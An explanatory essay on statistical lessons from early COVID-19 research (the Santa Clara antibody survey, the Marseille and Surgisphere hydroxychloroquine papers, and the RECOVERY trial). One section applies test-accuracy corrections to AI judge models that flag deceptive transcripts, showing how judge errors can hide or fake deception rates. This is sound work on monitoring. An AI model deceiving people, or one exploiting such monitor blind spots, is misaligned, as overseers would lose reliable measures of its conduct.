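The preprint also contained a plain mistake. The authors said their intervals allowed for uncertainty in the test's accuracy, but Jeffrey Spence, a geneticist at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that they had wrongly divided the variance by the size of the study, which made the intervals too narrow. A rough check supports him. With only 401 negative samples, the test's specificity has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, which the correction formula increases to just over 0.4. Yet the preprint's middle estimate of 2.75 percent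 had an interval of 2.0 to 3.5 percent, which implies a standard error of less than 0.4 points from all sources combined.

Bennett and Steyvers (2020) soon redid the analysis in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, dated 25 April, using a Bayesian model that estimated the infection rate and the test's accuracy together. They put the infection rate at 0.3 to 1.7 percent without weighting and 0.5 to 3.2 percent with it. Even after weighting, their model gave a 79 percent chance that the true rate was below the preprint's lowest estimate. The results depended on their starting assumptions, and the lower limit dropped almost to zero when they treated every infection rate as equally likely beforehand.

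*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) explains what went wrong in the preprint's analysis. The preprint used the delta method, a standard approximation that assumes the probability curve for the infection rate has a single symmetrical peak. In this data, the curve has a second peak at zero, which the delta method misses.

### The revision and the defence

Bendavid and colleagues answered quickly with a second version, dated 27 April. It used test results from 13 sets of negative samples, with 16 false positives in 3,324. The specificity was still 99.5 percent, but its interval narrowed to 99.2 to 99.7. Estimated prevalence was 1.2 percent without weighting (0.7 to 1.8) and 2.8 percent with it (1.3 to 4.7). They now put infections at 26 to 95 times the confirmed cases.

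They also argued that an infection rate of zero was absurd in a county with about 1,000 confirmed cases. They were right, as Gelman had already said, but the question was whether the survey added much to what those cases already showed. They also wrote, mistakenly, that all the positives could be false only if the test had perfect sensitivity. If nobody in the sample had been infected, sensitivity would make no difference.

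The survey's best evidence that some of its 50 positive results were real was in a table of symptoms. Of 188 volunteers who had lost their sense of smell in the previous two months, 21 tested positive. False positives alone would have produced about three. So well over a dozen of the 50 positives were probably real, which the test data alone could not show.

The same table makes the problem of relying on volunteers look worse. The authors tested for it by assuming that people with a cough and fever were three times too common in their sample, which would have added only two to four positives. But cough and fever were only weakly related to a positive result. If people who had lost their sense of smell were three times too common, they would have added about 14 positives. Without those 14, the unweighted estimate in the table above falls from 1.3 to about 0.8 percent.

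Pooling the 13 sets of negative samples also hid a lot of variation in the false positive rate. Seven sets had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8 percent. If the true rate had been the same everywhere, the largest set would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of showing no false positives in its 1,102 samples, as it did. In the survey's favour, the two sets of whole blood, which most closely matched its own samples, had no false positives in 811.

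Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias*, let the test's accuracy vary from one set of samples to another. They concluded that the survey was consistent with both the Stanford team's numbers and an infection rate near zero. They could not redo the weighting properly because the Stanford team was unable to share its raw data.

The peer-reviewed version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), came out 13 months after the preprint, with almost the same estimates as the preprint's second version. Its abstract no longer included the 50-to-85-fold claim and concluded that COVID-19 was "likely more widespread" than the case count indicated.

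### What later surveys found

No later survey could test the county as it was in early April, but other places give a rough comparison. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites an estimate of 0.9 percent for all of California at about the same time. *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in health care workers* reports antibodies in about 1.1 percent of hospital staff in Orange County, California, in May and June. Both figures are closer to the unweighted Santa Clara estimate than to the headline estimate.

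*Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* reported a household survey from August 2020 that included a random sample. It found that 3.9 percent of people had been infected, about five times the share reported as cases. Testing had been much scarcer in April, so a higher ratio of infections to reported cases in Santa Clara is plausible. But about 0.8 percent of those infected in King County had died, at least four times the rate in the Stanford preprint.

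In April, *Critics Say a Pair of California Antibody Studies Contain Critical Statistical Errors* (Bailey, 2020) had already pointed out that with such a low death rate, nearly everyone in New York City would have to have caught the virus to explain the city's deaths. A state survey announced the next day found antibodies in about a fifth of the city's residents.

### Whether open posting spread the error or exposed it

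Open posting did both, for different audiences. Specialists found the main error in two days and published a reanalysis in less than two weeks. The survey team had much better test data within ten days, and wrote that hundreds of scientists had sent comments, whereas a journal would probably have asked two or three reviewers. Johns Hopkins, which ran one of the organised efforts to review preprints quickly, also concluded that the data did not support the claim (Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*).

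The public mostly heard the original claim. Fraser and colleagues counted 26,763 tweets and 434 news stories about the preprint, and its authors promoted it in opinion articles and on national television. In Scientific American's *A High-Speed Scientific Hive Mind Emerged from the COVID Pandemic*, the biologists Joseph Bak-Coleman and Carl Bergstrom describe how people who opposed school closures and mask rules kept using the paper and ignored its critics.

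Publicizing the Santa Clara results without a paper would have been worse. Some of the same researchers worked on a similar survey in Los Angeles County, whose results first came out in a press release. Supporters cited them as confirmation of the Santa Clara figures while statisticians had no methods to examine.

The authors could have published almost as quickly and avoided most of the damage. They wrote that some of the useful comments came from epidemiologists and statisticians at their own university. Asking those colleagues first might have delayed the preprint by a few days, and the calculation with the 401 samples takes a few minutes.

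### The same arithmetic for automated judges

AI developers have the same problem when they measure how often a model misbehaves. People can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so developers often use a second AI model, called a judge, to flag the bad ones. Like an antibody test, a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity.

Suppose a judge flags 150 of 10,000 transcripts as deceptive, or 1.5 percent, and its specificity is 98.5 percent. The numerator of the correction formula is 0.015 + 0.985 − 1 = 0, so the best estimate is that the model never deceived anyone. Running the judge on a million transcripts would not help, because the false flags would grow in proportion. The developer needs better information about the judge. If a judge flags 0.1 percent of transcripts, it has to review about 3,000 transcripts known to be clean without flagging any before the developer can be confident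 that some of its flags are real. This is the same number as in the earlier test for rare behaviour.

Several recent papers apply the epidemiologists' formula to LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it to estimate how often a model answers correctly. The paper adds a method for choosing which transcripts people should label and a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's accuracy. The first Santa Clara preprint mishandled the same kind of uncertainty in its antibody test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimator behaves in large samples. But researchers still routinely report the raw scores, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

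That last paper also warns that the correction can do harm. The correction divides any error in the specificity by $Se + Sp - 1$, which the paper calls $J$. An error of 1 percentage point becomes 1.25 points for a good judge with $J = 0.8$ and 3.3 points for a weak one with $J = 0.3$.

Comparing two models is even riskier. Suppose neither model ever deceives anyone, but the judge's specificity is 99.5 percent on the first model's transcripts and 98.5 percent on the second's, perhaps because the second writes less clearly. A developer who measures the judge's accuracy only on the first model's transcripts will correctly estimate that the first model never deceives anyone. Applying the same correction to the second model gives 0.010/0.795, so an honest model appears to deceive people in about 1.3 percent of conversations.

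Developers can check the positives again, which the Stanford team did not do. The King County survey used a second kind of antibody test to confirm its results. If two tests each have a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag fewer than one uninfected person in 4,000. People can read the 150 flagged transcripts from an AI model in a day or two. A second AI judge is cheaper, but if it resembles the first, it may well make the same mistakes. People also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because rechecking the flagged ones cannot find deception that the judge missed.

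## Hydroxychloroquine and the Surgisphere papers

Critics found the main mistake in the Santa Clara survey within two days because the paper included the counts behind its estimate. Two studies of hydroxychloroquine, a cheap malaria drug, show how much publishing such data matters. In March 2020 a small study from Marseille seemed to show that the drug cured COVID-19, and in May a huge study in *The Lancet* seemed to show that it killed patients. Both results proved unreliable. The Marseille team had published enough detail for readers to see what was wrong, but the *Lancet* paper relied on records held by a company called Surgisphere, which would not let outsiders examine them.

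### The Marseille study

Doctors had some reason to try hydroxychloroquine. Both it and its close relative chloroquine stopped the virus from growing in laboratory cells, and doctors knew its side effects from decades of using it against malaria and autoimmune diseases. Chinese experts were already recommending chloroquine. On 16 March, a team led by Didier Raoult, a microbiologist who ran a research hospital in Marseille, posted a preprint about its first patients. A journal accepted the paper the next day, according to *COVID-19 Research*, and published it on 20 March. One of the authors was the journal's editor-in-chief, though another editor handled the review.

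Gautret, Lagier and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, gave hydroxychloroquine to 26 patients in Marseille and compared them with 16 untreated patients. They did not assign patients to the two groups at random. The untreated group consisted of Marseille patients who had refused the drug or could not take it, and patients at hospitals in other towns. The main outcome was whether a swab tested negative for the virus on the sixth day, and it did for 14 of 20 treated patients (70 percent) and 2 of 16 untreated patients (12.5 percent). All six patients who also received the antibiotic azithromycin tested negative, although one tested positive again two days later. The team recommended that COVID-19 patients receive both drugs.

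The team analysed only 20 of the 26 treated patients, leaving out six who stopped treatment early. Three of the six had gone to intensive care, one had died, one had left the hospital and one had nausea. Leaving out patients who get worse makes almost any drug look better than it is. The patient who died had tested negative the day before, which also shows that a negative swab is weak evidence that a treatment keeps people alive.

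*Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019* points out that five of the 16 patients in the control group had no test on the sixth day. The team counted them as still infected. The result depends heavily on how one counts these five and the six treated patients who were left out of the analysis.

| How the patients are counted | Treated patients negative on day 6 | Controls negative on day 6 |
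|---|---|---|
| As published | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Patients who stopped early count as still infected | 14 of 26 (54%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| The same, without the untested controls | 14 of 26 (54%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| The same, with the untested controls as negative | 14 of 26 (54%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In the third row, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result no longer passes the usual threshold. In the last row, hardly any difference remains. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the effects of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin* reports a similar analysis for hydroxychloroquine without the antibiotic. The published data were about 11 times more probable if the drug worked than if it did nothing. That ratio fell to about 4 when the analysis added back the patients who had deteriorated, and to about 2 when it left out the untested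 controls.

Even these calculations assume that the two groups were otherwise comparable. The treated patients were 14 years older on average, which probably made the drug look worse if the age difference mattered. But Valérie Giordanengo, a virologist in Nice and a co-author of the paper, later told the journal that she believed Marseille had tested with a different technique from Nice or had interpreted the results by different rules. All the treated patients were in Marseille, so a difference between laboratories could look like an effect of the drug.

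### Emergency use and a rush of trials

American television stations reported the study at once, and Donald Trump tweeted that the two drugs could be "game changers". On 28 March, eight days after the paper came out, the Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for patients who could not join a trial. The Marseille paper was the most prominent human evidence for the drug, but the earlier laboratory results and Chinese reports also contributed to the decision.

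Researchers also rushed to test it. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, searched the main US trial registry on 8 June and found 674 COVID-19 trials, of which 143 were testing hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine. Trials recruiting only in the United States planned to enrol 146,688 people, and more than two-thirds of those places (about 100,500) were in trials of these two drugs.

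Kouzy and colleagues warned that so many overlapping trials would compete for patients and might produce a positive result by chance. Of the 143 trials, 132 were randomised. If the drugs did nothing, about seven of those 132 would still, on average, find a difference at the usual 5% threshold, and about half of these differences would favour the drugs.

The journal was slow to act on the Marseille paper. According to Retraction Watch, the society that co-owns the journal said on 3 April 2020 that the paper did not meet its expected standard, but took no further action. In July the journal published critical reviews, one of which found that the results "do not justify any conclusion at all", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings and is fully irresponsible* (2020). The society still refused to withdraw the paper, saying that sharing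 observational data mattered at the height of a pandemic and that scientists should debate the findings in the open.

The retraction of *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (2020) came on 17 December 2024. By then, other papers had cited the study almost 3,400 times, more than any other retracted paper on COVID-19, according to Seenthis' *Controversial COVID study that promoted unproven treatment retracted after four-year saga*, a repost of a news article from *Nature*. The retraction notice from the publisher, Elsevier, focused on ethics and procedure. Elsevier could not confirm that the team had ethical approval before recruiting its first patients, and it thought that patients should have given specific consent to receive azithromycin.

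Elsevier also doubted that the timetable was possible. One author said recruitment began on 6 March. If the team submitted the paper on 16 March, every patient with six days of follow-up must have joined by 10 March. The notice gives the submission date as 20 March, the day of publication. Three authors, including Giordanengo, no longer wanted their names on the paper. Five others disputed the retraction, and one told *Nature* that he and Raoult were victims of "cyber-harassment". The notice does not mention the six patients the team left out, although readers had known about them since March 2020.

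### A database of 96,000 patients

By May, doctors were using hydroxychloroquine widely without a large randomised trial to guide them. On 22 May, *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) seemed to provide the missing evidence. (A macrolide is an antibiotic such as azithromycin.) The paper reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company near Chicago whose founder, Sapan Desai, was the second author. Surgisphere said it collected the records automatically from the hospitals' computer systems.

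Of the 81,144 patients who had not received either malaria drug, 9.3 percent had died, compared with 18.0 percent of those given hydroxychloroquine alone and 23.8 percent of those given it with an antibiotic. After adjusting for age, existing illnesses, severity and other factors, Mehra and colleagues estimated that hydroxychloroquine alone raised the rate of death by about a third. Dangerous heart rhythms occurred in 6.1 percent of treated patients and 0.3 percent of the others. Mehra and colleagues cautioned that an observational study could not establish cause and effect, and called for urgent confirmation from randomised trials.

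Regulators responded by stopping randomised trials. According to The BMJ's *Covid-19*, WHO halted the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its trial in more than 400 hospitals across 35 countries, while the trial's safety board reviewed the data. France halted its trials and changed its treatment advice. The British regulator asked hydroxychloroquine trials to pause recruitment. RECOVERY, the large British hospital trial, carried on because the independent committee that could see its interim results found no reason to stop.

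One of the trials that stopped was COPCOV, which was testing whether the two drugs could prevent infection in healthcare workers. Its British arm had enrolled its first participants the day before the *Lancet* paper appeared.

### What readers noticed

MORU, a research unit in Bangkok run by Mahidol and Oxford universities, was leading COPCOV, and its researchers soon suspected a problem with the data. James Watson, a statistician there, took his doubts to the blog where Andrew Gelman had criticised the Santa Clara survey a month earlier. On 28 May, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020), an open letter to the authors and *The Lancet*, set out ten objections. The first version had 146 signatories and a later one more than 200. The COPCOV researchers had an obvious interest in discrediting a paper that had stopped their trial, but anyone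 could check many of their objections against publicly available figures.

The Australian data were the easiest to check. The paper listed more COVID-19 deaths at its Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by then. According to KFF's *More Than 120 Medical Professionals Question Data Used In HCQ Lancet Study*, journalists at Guardian Australia also found that the data did not match health department records. Surgisphere replied that it had listed one Asian hospital under the wrong continent, and *The Lancet* published a correction that left 63 Australian patients in the paper.

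The African figures were also hard to believe. They implied that hospitals linked to Surgisphere had treated nearly a quarter of the continent's COVID-19 cases and recorded 40 percent of its deaths. These hospitals would have needed electronic records and heart monitors able to detect an abnormal rhythm lasting six seconds. Across the whole study, the average dose of hydroxychloroquine was about 100 milligrams a day above the FDA's recommendation, even though two-thirds of the patients were in North America.

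A statistician could also be suspicious of how similar the continents were. The share of patients taking antiviral drugs was between 40.2 and 40.8 percent on five continents and 38.4 percent on the sixth. With about 3,600 patients in South America and 4,400 in Africa, chance alone would typically produce differences of this size even if every continent had the same underlying rate. But hospitals around the world had different drugs and followed different guidelines, so the shares should have varied more. Mandeep Mehra, the Harvard cardiologist who was the lead author, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the consistency of the results, telling The Hospitalist that the authors were "fairly reassured" to find the same signal in every region.

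The critics then looked at an earlier paper by Mehra, Desai and others, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published on 1 May. It used Surgisphere data on 8,910 patients and found that common blood pressure drugs did not make COVID-19 more deadly. *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results* (Watson and colleagues, 2020) showed on 2 June that its numbers were no more plausible. The May paper included 346 patients admitted to three Turkish hospitals by 15 March, but Turkey's health ministry had confirmed only 191 cases nationwide by 18 March. It also included 706 patients from seven British hospitals, when no London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases. Few people had checked the paper in the month since its publication, perhaps because its reassuring conclusion had not stopped any trials.

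### Records that only the company could see

Both papers had passed peer review at leading medical journals. The *Lancet* manuscript described a well-run registry with certified procedures and validation against financial records. Its reviewers could have noticed the implausible numbers, as readers did, but they had no hospital files to check the tables against.

Mehra's co-authors were hardly better placed to check the data independently. Desai had supervised the data collection and done the statistical analysis, and the only person thanked for reviewing the statistics worked for Surgisphere. The *Lancet* paper stated that Mehra and Amit Patel, another co-author, had full access to all the data. But TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset* reported that when the *New England Journal* paper was retracted two weeks later, its authors wrote that not all of them had had access to the raw data. Perhaps the earlier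 statement referred to Surgisphere's tables.

When Watson and others asked for the data, Mehra replied that agreements with governments and hospitals did not allow the authors to share them. Both journals had signed a pledge on sharing COVID-19 data, but *The Lancet* had published the paper without the data availability statement the pledge called for, according to The BMJ. Patient privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but a much weaker reason to refuse to name any hospital. An editor with a list of the 671 hospitals could have telephoned ten of them and asked whether they supplied data to Surgisphere.

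The two journals published formal warnings about the papers on 2 and 3 June. Mehra and two of his co-authors had commissioned an independent review of the database, with Desai's consent. The reviewers asked for the full dataset, the contracts with hospitals and an audit report, but Surgisphere refused, saying that this would break its agreements with clients, and the reviewers withdrew. On 4 June, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) retracted the *Lancet* paper, writing in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Desai did not sign that retraction, but he did sign the *New England Journal* one, which followed about an hour later.

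Access to data was therefore the safeguard missing from the Surgisphere papers. Access was not enough in Marseille, where critics had the data, found the problems in days and still waited almost five years for a retraction. *The Lancet* retracted its Surgisphere paper after 13 days, because there was nothing left to debate once the authors could not show where the numbers came from.

MORU's researchers concluded that journals should not accept papers based on inaccessible data, and that regulators should check that published data are sound before acting on them. The second lesson is harder to follow in an emergency, because a regulator who spends two weeks checking a report that a drug kills people may be leaving patients at risk. WHO's approach was reasonable. It paused one arm of its trial, had the safety board review the trial's own randomised data, and restarted the arm within about ten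 days, after the board found no problem. Britain's regulator had still not let COPCOV resume several days after the retraction.

### What the randomised trials found

RECOVERY's investigators announced their result on 5 June, the day after the retractions. They had assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care, and found no benefit. The table compares the final figures with those from Solidarity and the retracted *Lancet* paper.

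| Study | Deaths with hydroxychloroquine | Deaths without it | Relative rate of death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* paper, observational, retracted | 543 of 3,016 (18.0%) | 7,530 of 81,144 (9.3%) | 1.34 (1.22–1.46) |
| RECOVERY, randomised | 421 of 1,561 (27.0%) | 790 of 3,155 (25.0%) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |
| Solidarity, randomised | 104 of 947 (11.0%) | 84 of 906 (9.3%) | 1.19 (0.89–1.59) |

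RECOVERY's confidence interval excludes any reduction in deaths larger than about 3 percent. It also excludes the increase of a third that had stopped the other trials, but not a smaller increase. Patients given hydroxychloroquine in RECOVERY were somewhat less likely to leave the hospital alive within 28 days. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency authorisation on 15 June, and WHO ended Solidarity's hydroxychloroquine arm the same month.

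The best-known estimate of how many people the drug killed came in early 2024, when Alexiane Pradelle and colleagues put the toll at almost 17,000 hospital patients in six countries during the first wave. They multiplied the number of patients who received the drug by their death rate, and then by an 11 percent increase in risk taken from a combined analysis of randomised trials. The journal retracted this paper too, that August, saying that the Belgian data were unreliable and that Pradelle's team had wrongly assumed that all patients received the same treatment.

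Belgium accounted for only about 240 of the deaths, so the Belgian error alone hardly changes the total. The 11 percent figure matters much more, because the combined analysis gave a range of 2 to 20 percent, and at 2 percent the same calculation gives about 3,100 deaths. The drug may well have killed some patients, but nobody has a reliable count.

### The interrupted prevention trial

RECOVERY and Solidarity tested hydroxychloroquine on patients already ill enough to be in hospital. Antiviral drugs work best early in COVID-19, when there is most virus in the body, so these trials could not show whether the drug prevents the disease. COPCOV was meant to test prevention in 40,000 participants, but it had enrolled only 4,652 when recruitment ended in March 2022.

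Schilling, Mukaka and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluation of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for the prevention of COVID-19 (COPCOV)* that 240 of 2,320 people who took one of the drugs for three months developed symptomatic COVID-19, compared with 284 of 2,332 who took a placebo. This was a 15 percent reduction (confidence interval 0 to 28 percent). Pooling the results with those of 11 earlier prevention trials gave a 20 percent reduction (confidence interval 9 to 29 percent).

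This is much better evidence than the Marseille study, but it is not conclusive. There were so few participants that the investigators had to change their main outcome partway through and count infections that showed up only in antibody tests. The drugs seemed to prevent more than half of the cases confirmed by swab (24 cases against 56), but only about an eighth of those diagnosed from blood serum, and a reduction that small could easily be due to chance. Antibody tests are less precise than swab tests and may have hidden part of a real effect. About a quarter of participants had no usable antibody result.

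The safety results were clearer. Nobody died, and severe adverse events were less common with the drugs than with the placebo. The participants were healthy and had a median age of 29, so the results are weak evidence about older patients in hospital, but they don't support the idea that ordinary doses of the drug are dangerous for the people who would have taken it as prevention.

Schilling and colleagues attribute the shortfall in participants to the arrival of vaccines and to controversies over the drug, including the early enthusiasm and the false alarm about heart damage. The shortfall made the trial's estimate much less precise. If COPCOV had enrolled all 40,000 people, with the same rate of illness and the same 15 percent reduction, its interval would have run from about 10 to 20 percent, which would have been convincing evidence of a modest benefit. If the drug had no benefit, a trial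 of that size could have shown that too.

If the benefit is real and infection rates matched those in COPCOV, a million healthcare workers taking the drug for three months would have had about 18,000 fewer symptomatic infections. We don't know how many lives this would have saved, because none of the prevention trials recorded a death. Schilling and colleagues, who published their result in September 2024, think there is little reason to use the drug this way now, but that there could have been a case for it in 2020, when healthcare workers had no vaccine.

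## The RECOVERY trial

On 16 June 2020, eleven days after their hydroxychloroquine result, RECOVERY's investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. No other drug had been shown to do this. They had begun writing the protocol only 99 days earlier. The Marseille study and the Surgisphere papers came out sooner but settled nothing. RECOVERY reached a reliable answer before most of the observational work did, even though randomised trials have a reputation for being slow.

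### Ten days from first draft to first patient

Peter Horby and Martin Landray, the Oxford researchers who led the trial, wanted it running before British hospitals filled up. According to The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial*, Landray knew that delays had hampered research on Ebola treatments, because the outbreak had passed by the time everything was in place.

The investigators began drafting on 9 March, applied for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March and enrolled their first patient on 19 March (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*). Britain's chief medical officers had made the trial a national priority, so it did not have to queue for decisions from ethics committees, regulators and hospitals, according to Oxford Population Health, one of the departments that ran it. Three software developers built the first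 versions of the main computer systems in 72 hours, a job that would normally take months. By 24 April, the trial had 7,586 patients at 172 sites.

### What the investigators cut and what they kept

RECOVERY followed the model of ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments that enrolled more than 17,000 patients by giving busy hospitals as little extra work as possible. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025; Landray is a co-author) compares RECOVERY with a conventional trial, and most of the table below comes from that comparison.

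| | Conventional trial | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Complex rules, often needing laboratory results | In hospital with suspected or confirmed COVID-19, and suitable in the doctor's opinion |
| Consent and training | Long forms and extensive staff training | An information sheet of two or three pages and 20 minutes of training |
| Data from hospitals | Long, detailed forms | One page on entry and another at death, discharge or 28 days |
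| Checks | Monitors compare forms with medical records, often on site visits | Central checks against national health records |
| Blinding | Often a placebo, so that nobody knows who gets the drug | None |

The investigators kept random allocation, a very large sample, death within 28 days as the main outcome, and follow-up of nearly every patient. The final dexamethasone analysis had complete information on deaths for 99.9 percent of patients.

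The cuts did little damage because the investigators kept random allocation and an outcome, death, that does not need a panel of experts to judge. Random allocation made the groups comparable, so the trial could leave out most of the patient data that observational studies use for that purpose.

### Several drugs and one control group

RECOVERY is a platform trial, a standing randomised trial that tests several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop them as it runs. In the first wave it compared four drugs with usual care: dexamethasone, hydroxychloroquine, the HIV treatment lopinavir-ritonavir and the antibiotic azithromycin. All four shared one control group, which had two patients for each patient on a given drug.

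This ratio makes the best use of the patients. If a trial has $k$ drugs, with $n$ patients on each and $c$ controls, it needs $N = kn + c$ patients in all, and the variance of each comparison is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{c}$$

For a fixed $N$, this is smallest when $c = n\sqrt{k}$. With four drugs, the control group should therefore be twice as large as each treatment group. A trial of four drugs with 2,000 patients each and 4,000 shared controls needs 12,000 patients. Four separate trials of the same precision, each with its own control group, would need about 21,300.

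If a doctor thought that a patient definitely needed dexamethasone or definitely should not have it, the investigators left that patient out of the dexamethasone comparison. The trial therefore compared patients on dexamethasone only with patients who could equally well have received it. Of the 11,303 patients enrolled by 8 June, 9,355 were eligible for dexamethasone. The computer assigned 2,104 of them to the drug, 4,321 to usual care alone, and the rest to other drugs.

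A patient given one of the four drugs still couldn't be used to test the other three. From late April, the investigators avoided this problem for most new treatments by using a factorial design, in which the computer makes a separate random choice for each treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one coin toss for aspirin and another for the gout drug colchicine. About 500 get aspirin and 500 do not, and about half of each group also gets colchicine, so both drugs can be tested on all 1,000 patients. In the winter of 2020–21, more than 10,000 people joined each of these two comparisons without reducing the number of patients available for the others.

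At first the planned sample size was "as many as possible". By mid-May about 25 percent of patients were dying within 28 days. The investigators settled on 2,000 treated patients and 4,000 controls before they had seen results for any drug. They wanted at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths at a significance threshold of 1 percent, stricter than the usual 5 percent. Sandercock and colleagues give this calculation for a death rate of 25 percent, but the trial's paper, by Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), gives it for 20 percent. The 90 percent figure matches the lower death rate, and at 25 percent the chance of detection was about 97 percent.

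### What a trial of 130 patients can show

Most other studies were far smaller. Maguire, McLean and colleagues (2020), in *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, found 728 active studies registered by 3 April 2020. The median planned enrolment was 130 people, and 74 percent of the studies had a single site.

Take the earlier example of a drug that lowers the death rate from 25 to 20 percent, and suppose a trial gives it to 65 patients and compares them with 65 others. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

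$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{65}+\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{65}} \approx 0.073$$

or 7.3 percentage points, when the real effect is only 5. About a quarter of such trials would show more deaths with the drug than without it. Only about one in ten would pass the usual threshold for declaring an effect, and to do so it would have to show a fall of about 14 points, nearly three times the true benefit. With 2,000 treated patients and 4,000 controls, the standard error is 1.1 points.

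Many of the small trials never finished. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues, 2020) identified 683 trials from the first 100 days, with a median target of 118 participants. Fewer than half planned to report deaths. By 6 July, 35 had finished, with 9,551 participants in total, fewer than RECOVERY alone had enrolled a month earlier. Another survey, *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials*, found that only 66 of 580 treatment trials registered by 19 April were complete five months later.

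Researchers can sometimes make up for the small size of trials by pooling their results, but that works best when the trials measure the same outcome. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. Sixty-three differed from an earlier trial only in their main outcome, and sometimes only because one measured the time to death and the other the death rate. The share of trials counted as redundant was 4 percent if two trials had to match in almost every respect, including the comparison group and main outcome, and 82 percent if they only had to test the same treatment in similar patients at the same phase of research.

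Hutchinson and colleagues judged that only 30 percent of the 194 trials they could fully assess were likely to be informative. That is too harsh, because their test of design quality required every trial to be double-blind. Most of the trials that failed the test did so for lack of blinding, and RECOVERY would have failed for the same reason.

### The committee that saw the results

An independent data monitoring committee reviews RECOVERY's interim results and advises whether the trial should continue, while the investigators do not see them. Such committees usually meet every six to twelve months. This one first met on 31 March 2020, when the trial had 151 patients, and then met every two weeks until the end of July. Two statisticians ran the analyses separately and compared their results before each meeting. The trial had two partly in case one caught the virus.

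The committee had no fixed stopping rule. Under its charter, it had to judge whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough "to affect national and global treatment strategies". In practice, members did not expect to recommend stopping early for benefit unless deaths had fallen by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. A threshold this strict prevents most of the false results that come from checking the data repeatedly. A useless drug has about a 1 in 370 chance of appearing to help or harm by 3 standard errors at any one look, so the chance of a false result over ten looks is at most 2.7 percent, compared with 19 percent at the usual threshold.

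On 28 May, when 1,998 patients had been assigned to dexamethasone, deaths were 14 percent lower than with usual care. The difference was about 2.6 standard errors (p = 0.0098), short of the committee's threshold. The drug also seemed to be harming patients who did not need oxygen, so the committee wanted complete follow-up before anyone announced a result. The investigators, who still had not seen the results, closed the comparison on 8 June because it had reached its planned size.

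Sandercock and colleagues, the committee's members, describe repeated pressure from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. In mid-May the interim figures showed slightly more deaths with hydroxychloroquine, though chance could easily explain the difference. When the Surgisphere paper on the drug appeared, the MHRA told the investigators to stop recruiting to that arm immediately, then asked to see the interim death figures. The committee reviewed the data over a holiday weekend and refused to share the figures, and the MHRA eventually let recruitment continue. The committee feared that a regulator who saw early results might close an arm too soon, and that the figures might leak. It also thought regulators could judge the final results more objectively if they had not seen the interim ones.

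The committee was probably right to let the hydroxychloroquine arm continue, although some patients may have died as a result. Another 174 patients were assigned to the drug between the committee's meeting on 13 May and the closure of the arm. In RECOVERY's later analysis, deaths within six months were 3.1 percentage points higher with hydroxychloroquine. If the drug caused all of that difference, about five of the 174 died because of it. But stopping in May would have left the world with an inconclusive trial and a database that looked fraudulent, while doctors in many countries were still prescribing the drug.

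A similar dispute followed in the autumn. Regeneron reported on 30 October that its own trial had paused an antibody treatment for patients on high-flow oxygen or ventilators because of a possible safety problem. Within a week, RECOVERY's committee reviewed its data, and its chair spoke in confidence to the chair of the other trial's committee. RECOVERY's committee recommended continuing, but the MHRA kept asking for the unblinded results. It finally accepted the total numbers of patients and deaths, with treated and untreated patients combined. The treatment turned out to help patients who had not made their own antibodies, whatever breathing support they were receiving.

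### What dexamethasone did

The final results depended strongly on how much help patients needed with breathing when they joined.

| Support on joining the trial | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Relative rate of death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
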